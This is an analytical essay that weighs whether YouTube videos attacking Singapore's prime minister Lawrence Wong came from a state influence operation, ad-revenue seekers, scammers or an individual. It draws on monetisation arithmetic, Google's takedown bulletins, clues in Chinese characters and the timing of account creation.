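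Any views from bots would reduce these figures, since advertisers do not knowingly pay for them. If views were unevenly distributed and most of the videos had about 3,400 each, those videos would cover their costs at US$1 per thousand views but not at US$0.50.

A new channel also earns nothing from advertising, because YouTube shares this income only with channels in its partner programme. Joining usually requires 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. A channel with ten videos and 10,000 views on each would reach 4,000 hours if views averaged 2.4 minutes. Gaining 1,000 subscribers may take longer, and YouTube's rules against mass-produced videos could still keep the channel out.

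Advertisements on the videos would not prove that the makers were paid, because YouTube can show advertisements on channels outside its Partner Programme and keep the money.

None of these rates applies to Douyin or Weibo, where creators also depend on sales and tips. A video that had already made money there would cost almost nothing to upload to YouTube, so any income from it would be profit.

### What each explanation predicts

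Evidence helps show who made the videos only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose nine in ten state operations reuse scripts, and eight in ten commercial ones do. Finding reused scripts would then multiply the odds of a state operation by only 9/8.

The ratings in the table are judgements about how well each explanation predicts what CNA found. A mixture of commercial and state motives would predict much the same findings as advertising income alone.

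| Evidence | State-backed operation | Advertising income | Audience for later scams | Individual with a political cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles in traditional characters | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Attacks on other world leaders | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Singapore as both America's pawn and its betrayer | Possible | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Identical scripts | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible |
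| Rapid replacement of channels | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Focus on Wong's fall and Singapore's decline | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely |

The traditional characters suggest that the videos were not aimed mainly at Singaporeans, because Singapore uses simplified ones. They are consistent with a business seeking viewers in Taiwan and Hong Kong, or with a Chinese state campaign aimed at Taiwan or at Chinese communities overseas.

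The channels' attacks on other leaders make a personal grudge against Wong less likely, but they don't show whether a government or someone seeking traffic made the videos, since both have reasons to cover several countries. Knowing which leaders the channels left alone would help, but the published summaries of CNA's investigation do not list the other leaders attacked. Stories that Xi Jinping is about to lose power are common on Chinese-language YouTube and closely resemble the one about Wong. If the channels CNA investigated also carried those stories, a Chinese state operation would be very unlikely, and a creator living in mainland China would have been taking a serious risk.

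The contradictory stories about the United States look more like an attempt to get clicks than an attempt to promote a policy, but they could still come from a political operation. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly list of accounts the company has closed, includes 21 channels with Korean content that both supported and criticised the South Korean government, and 27 that did the same in Tagalog about the Philippine government. Google treated both groups as coordinated influence operations. A group may post on both sides to inflame an argument, or because it works for more than one client.

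Of the evidence, the videos' quick return best fits a state operation. A funded political operator can replace a closed channel at once, while one who depends on advertising has to gain subscribers and qualify for payment again. But at US$2 a video, a commercial operator can afford to lose many channels if a few last long enough to earn money. Some may also keep older channels that already qualify in reserve.

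Frequent closures are a bigger problem for the scam explanation, because a scammer has to keep a channel long enough to build a loyal audience. Attacking a prime minister is also a risky way to build one, since a cooking or health channel would attract less attention from officials. No public report describes a video about Wong that asked viewers for money, but this is only weak evidence against the scam explanation. A scammer would ask after gaining viewers' trust, and YouTube may have closed the channels before then.

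Beijing has an obvious interest in videos that portray Singapore as an American pawn, but it is harder to see what it gains from a rumour that Lee is about to remove Wong. A creator who needs clicks would want the rumour more, because a feud between leaders has characters and suspense and can continue for months. A government that wanted Singaporeans to trust their leaders less might also spread it, so the rumour is only moderate evidence for the commercial explanation.

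State-linked channels in Chinese are not rare on YouTube, which makes a state campaign a more plausible explanation for the videos. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) and the bulletin for the following quarter record the closure of more than 15,000 YouTube channels in one continuing network linked to China. The network published in Chinese and English about China and American foreign affairs. However, Google closes far more channels for ordinary spam.

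Neither bulletin mentions Singapore as a target. This is mild evidence against a state-backed operation, because Google lists small and specific cases. In January it closed 147 China-linked channels with Chinese content critical of Canadian officials and a social media personality based in Canada. In June it listed a single China-linked channel that criticised the Philippines.

The omission has other possible explanations. YouTube closed the flagged channels under its spam policy and may never have investigated who owned them. Some of them could also be among the 15,000, since the bulletins do not name individual channels.

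### Why Mandarin or a Chinese AI tool does not identify a government

Google has linked several operators to places that an outsider would not have guessed from their language or cause. In February 2026 it closed 148 channels linked to Bangladesh that posted in French in support of a politician from Benin. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2024) describes 33 French-language channels that praised China and criticised the West. Google linked them to individuals in Cameroon and Haiti. The bulletin also lists a Chinese-language blog that supported Taiwan's unification with China. Google linked the blog to Taiwan.

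Whether the subtitles use simplified or traditional characters is also limited evidence of where the videos were made, because software can easily convert one to the other. Even text written in Taiwan may repeat claims from the mainland, as some of CTi's videos did.

Converting simplified Chinese to traditional sometimes leaves traces. Simplified Chinese uses 后 for both "after" and "empress", while traditional Chinese writes "after" as 後, so poor conversion software can choose the wrong character. Vocabulary can also be a clue, since a video is usually 视频 on the mainland and 影片 in Taiwan. A linguist with the subtitles could look for such signs, but they would show at most where the wording came from, not who made the videos, because a language model trained largely on mainland text might give a Taiwanese user mainland vocabulary.

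Ang mentions DeepSeek's models among the tools in use, but anyone can download them, so their use is almost no evidence of a user's nationality. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that China-linked accounts had used an American chatbot. If Chinese operators use American tools, people elsewhere can be expected to use Chinese ones.

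None of this makes a Chinese operator unlikely. Mainland China has most of the world's Mandarin speakers and a large industry that makes videos of this kind, so it is a reasonable first guess for where the scripts were written. But only a small share of its more than a billion people work for the state, so scripts written there would not by themselves show that the state was involved.

### Whether "coordinated" is the right word

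The OECD monitor's AI-generated summary calls all the videos a "coordinated disinformation campaign". CNA found accounts created minutes apart and identical videos uploaded at the same time, which supports the word "coordinated" for at least ten channels.

Copying cannot easily explain simultaneous uploads, because a copier has to see the original first. Creation times are also evidence of whether the channels are connected. If 30 unrelated people each opened a channel at a random moment within the same 90 days, the chance that at least two channels would be created within five minutes of each other is about 3%, or about 10% if everyone opened their channels during the same eight hours of the day. One close pair could therefore be a coincidence, but several, combined with matching uploads, almost certainly are not.

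A single operator is the simplest explanation for those ten channels. A supplier could also produce the pattern by selling ready-made accounts with scripts and finished videos, and uploading the videos for its customers. The supplier would then be coordinating production, but the customers might not know about each other and might have different motives.

Copying remains a good explanation for the other 20 or more channels. Comparing when the channels uploaded each shared script would help test this. Copies should appear hours or days after the original and in no fixed order, whereas uploads by a common operator would repeatedly appear at about the same time.

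A coordinated group of channels need not be run by a government. Ten channels run by one person but presented as separate news programmes fit the definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, even if the only aim is advertising money. Google reports coordination separately from who was behind it. Between April and June 2026, it closed 449 channels with Korean political content as parts of 11 coordinated campaigns, but it named no country or organisation behind them. 김 (2026), in *구글, 한국 정치 유튜브 449개 폐쇄⋯5월에만 367개[종합]*, noted that Google does name a country when it has confirmed a link.

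### What it would take to identify the makers

Google is in the best position to find out who ran the channels. It holds three kinds of data that outsiders cannot see:

- Registration data, such as phone numbers, recovery addresses and the internet addresses and devices used to sign in. Shared details would connect channels that look separate.
- Payment data. A channel that earns advertising income needs an account with AdSense, Google's payment programme, which records a payee. Several channels paying into one account would be strong evidence of a common owner.
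- Upload data, including exact times, the original files and videos that the public can no longer watch.

Operators can hide their location or buy accounts that other people registered, so account records may not show who runs a channel. Payment records would identify whoever collects the advertising money, but not anyone else who may be paying them. If the channels never joined YouTube's partner programme, there may be no payment records, which would count against the explanation that the videos were made for advertising money.

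Advertising income would not rule out a political operation. Huntley (2022) reported in *TAG Bulletin* that Google had closed seven channels and three AdSense accounts used in a China-linked campaign that praised China's semiconductor and technology industries. A state-backed group may collect advertising money to cover its costs, or because it is available.

To show that a government was responsible, investigators would also have to find out who instructed the person who made the videos. Contracts, payments from an official body or leaked orders would be the best evidence. Sign-in details that matched a known state operation would also help. Google could check for such a match, but it is unlikely to have the contracts.

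Even a finding from Google would need some explanation before outsiders could rely on it. In the third quarter of 2026, the company closed more than 19,000 channels that supported Indonesia's government. The Straits Times (2026), in *Indonesia asks Google to clarify removal of 19,000 YouTube channels, ministry says*, reports that the country's digital ministry then asked Google for its methods, its error rates and how it had determined where the operators were. Indonesia's government had an interest in casting doubt on the closures, but these were the right questions to ask. Google gave Reuters a general statement that it enforces its policies regardless of political viewpoint. *What the mass purge of Indonesia-linked YouTube channels says* (The Star, 2026) reports that Google acknowledged in its meeting with the ministry that it had not sufficiently explained its findings.

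Singapore's government has not publicly said who made the February videos. In its March answer to Fadli Fawzi, MDDI named nobody but referred to "such disinformation campaigns", which implies intent but not the involvement of a foreign state. Tong later said there was no evidence of a coordinated government campaign, but he was referring only to the June posts.

The government's silence is hard to interpret, because it has avoided naming countries before. SG101's *Singapore in a HyperConnected World*, a page on a government education site, still does not name the other country in its account of the 2016 and 2017 campaign. Officials may know who made the Wong videos and prefer not to damage relations with a large trading partner, or they may have found that a few people made them for advertising money. Either way, Singapore has made no public accusation about these videos for the Chinese government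 to answer.
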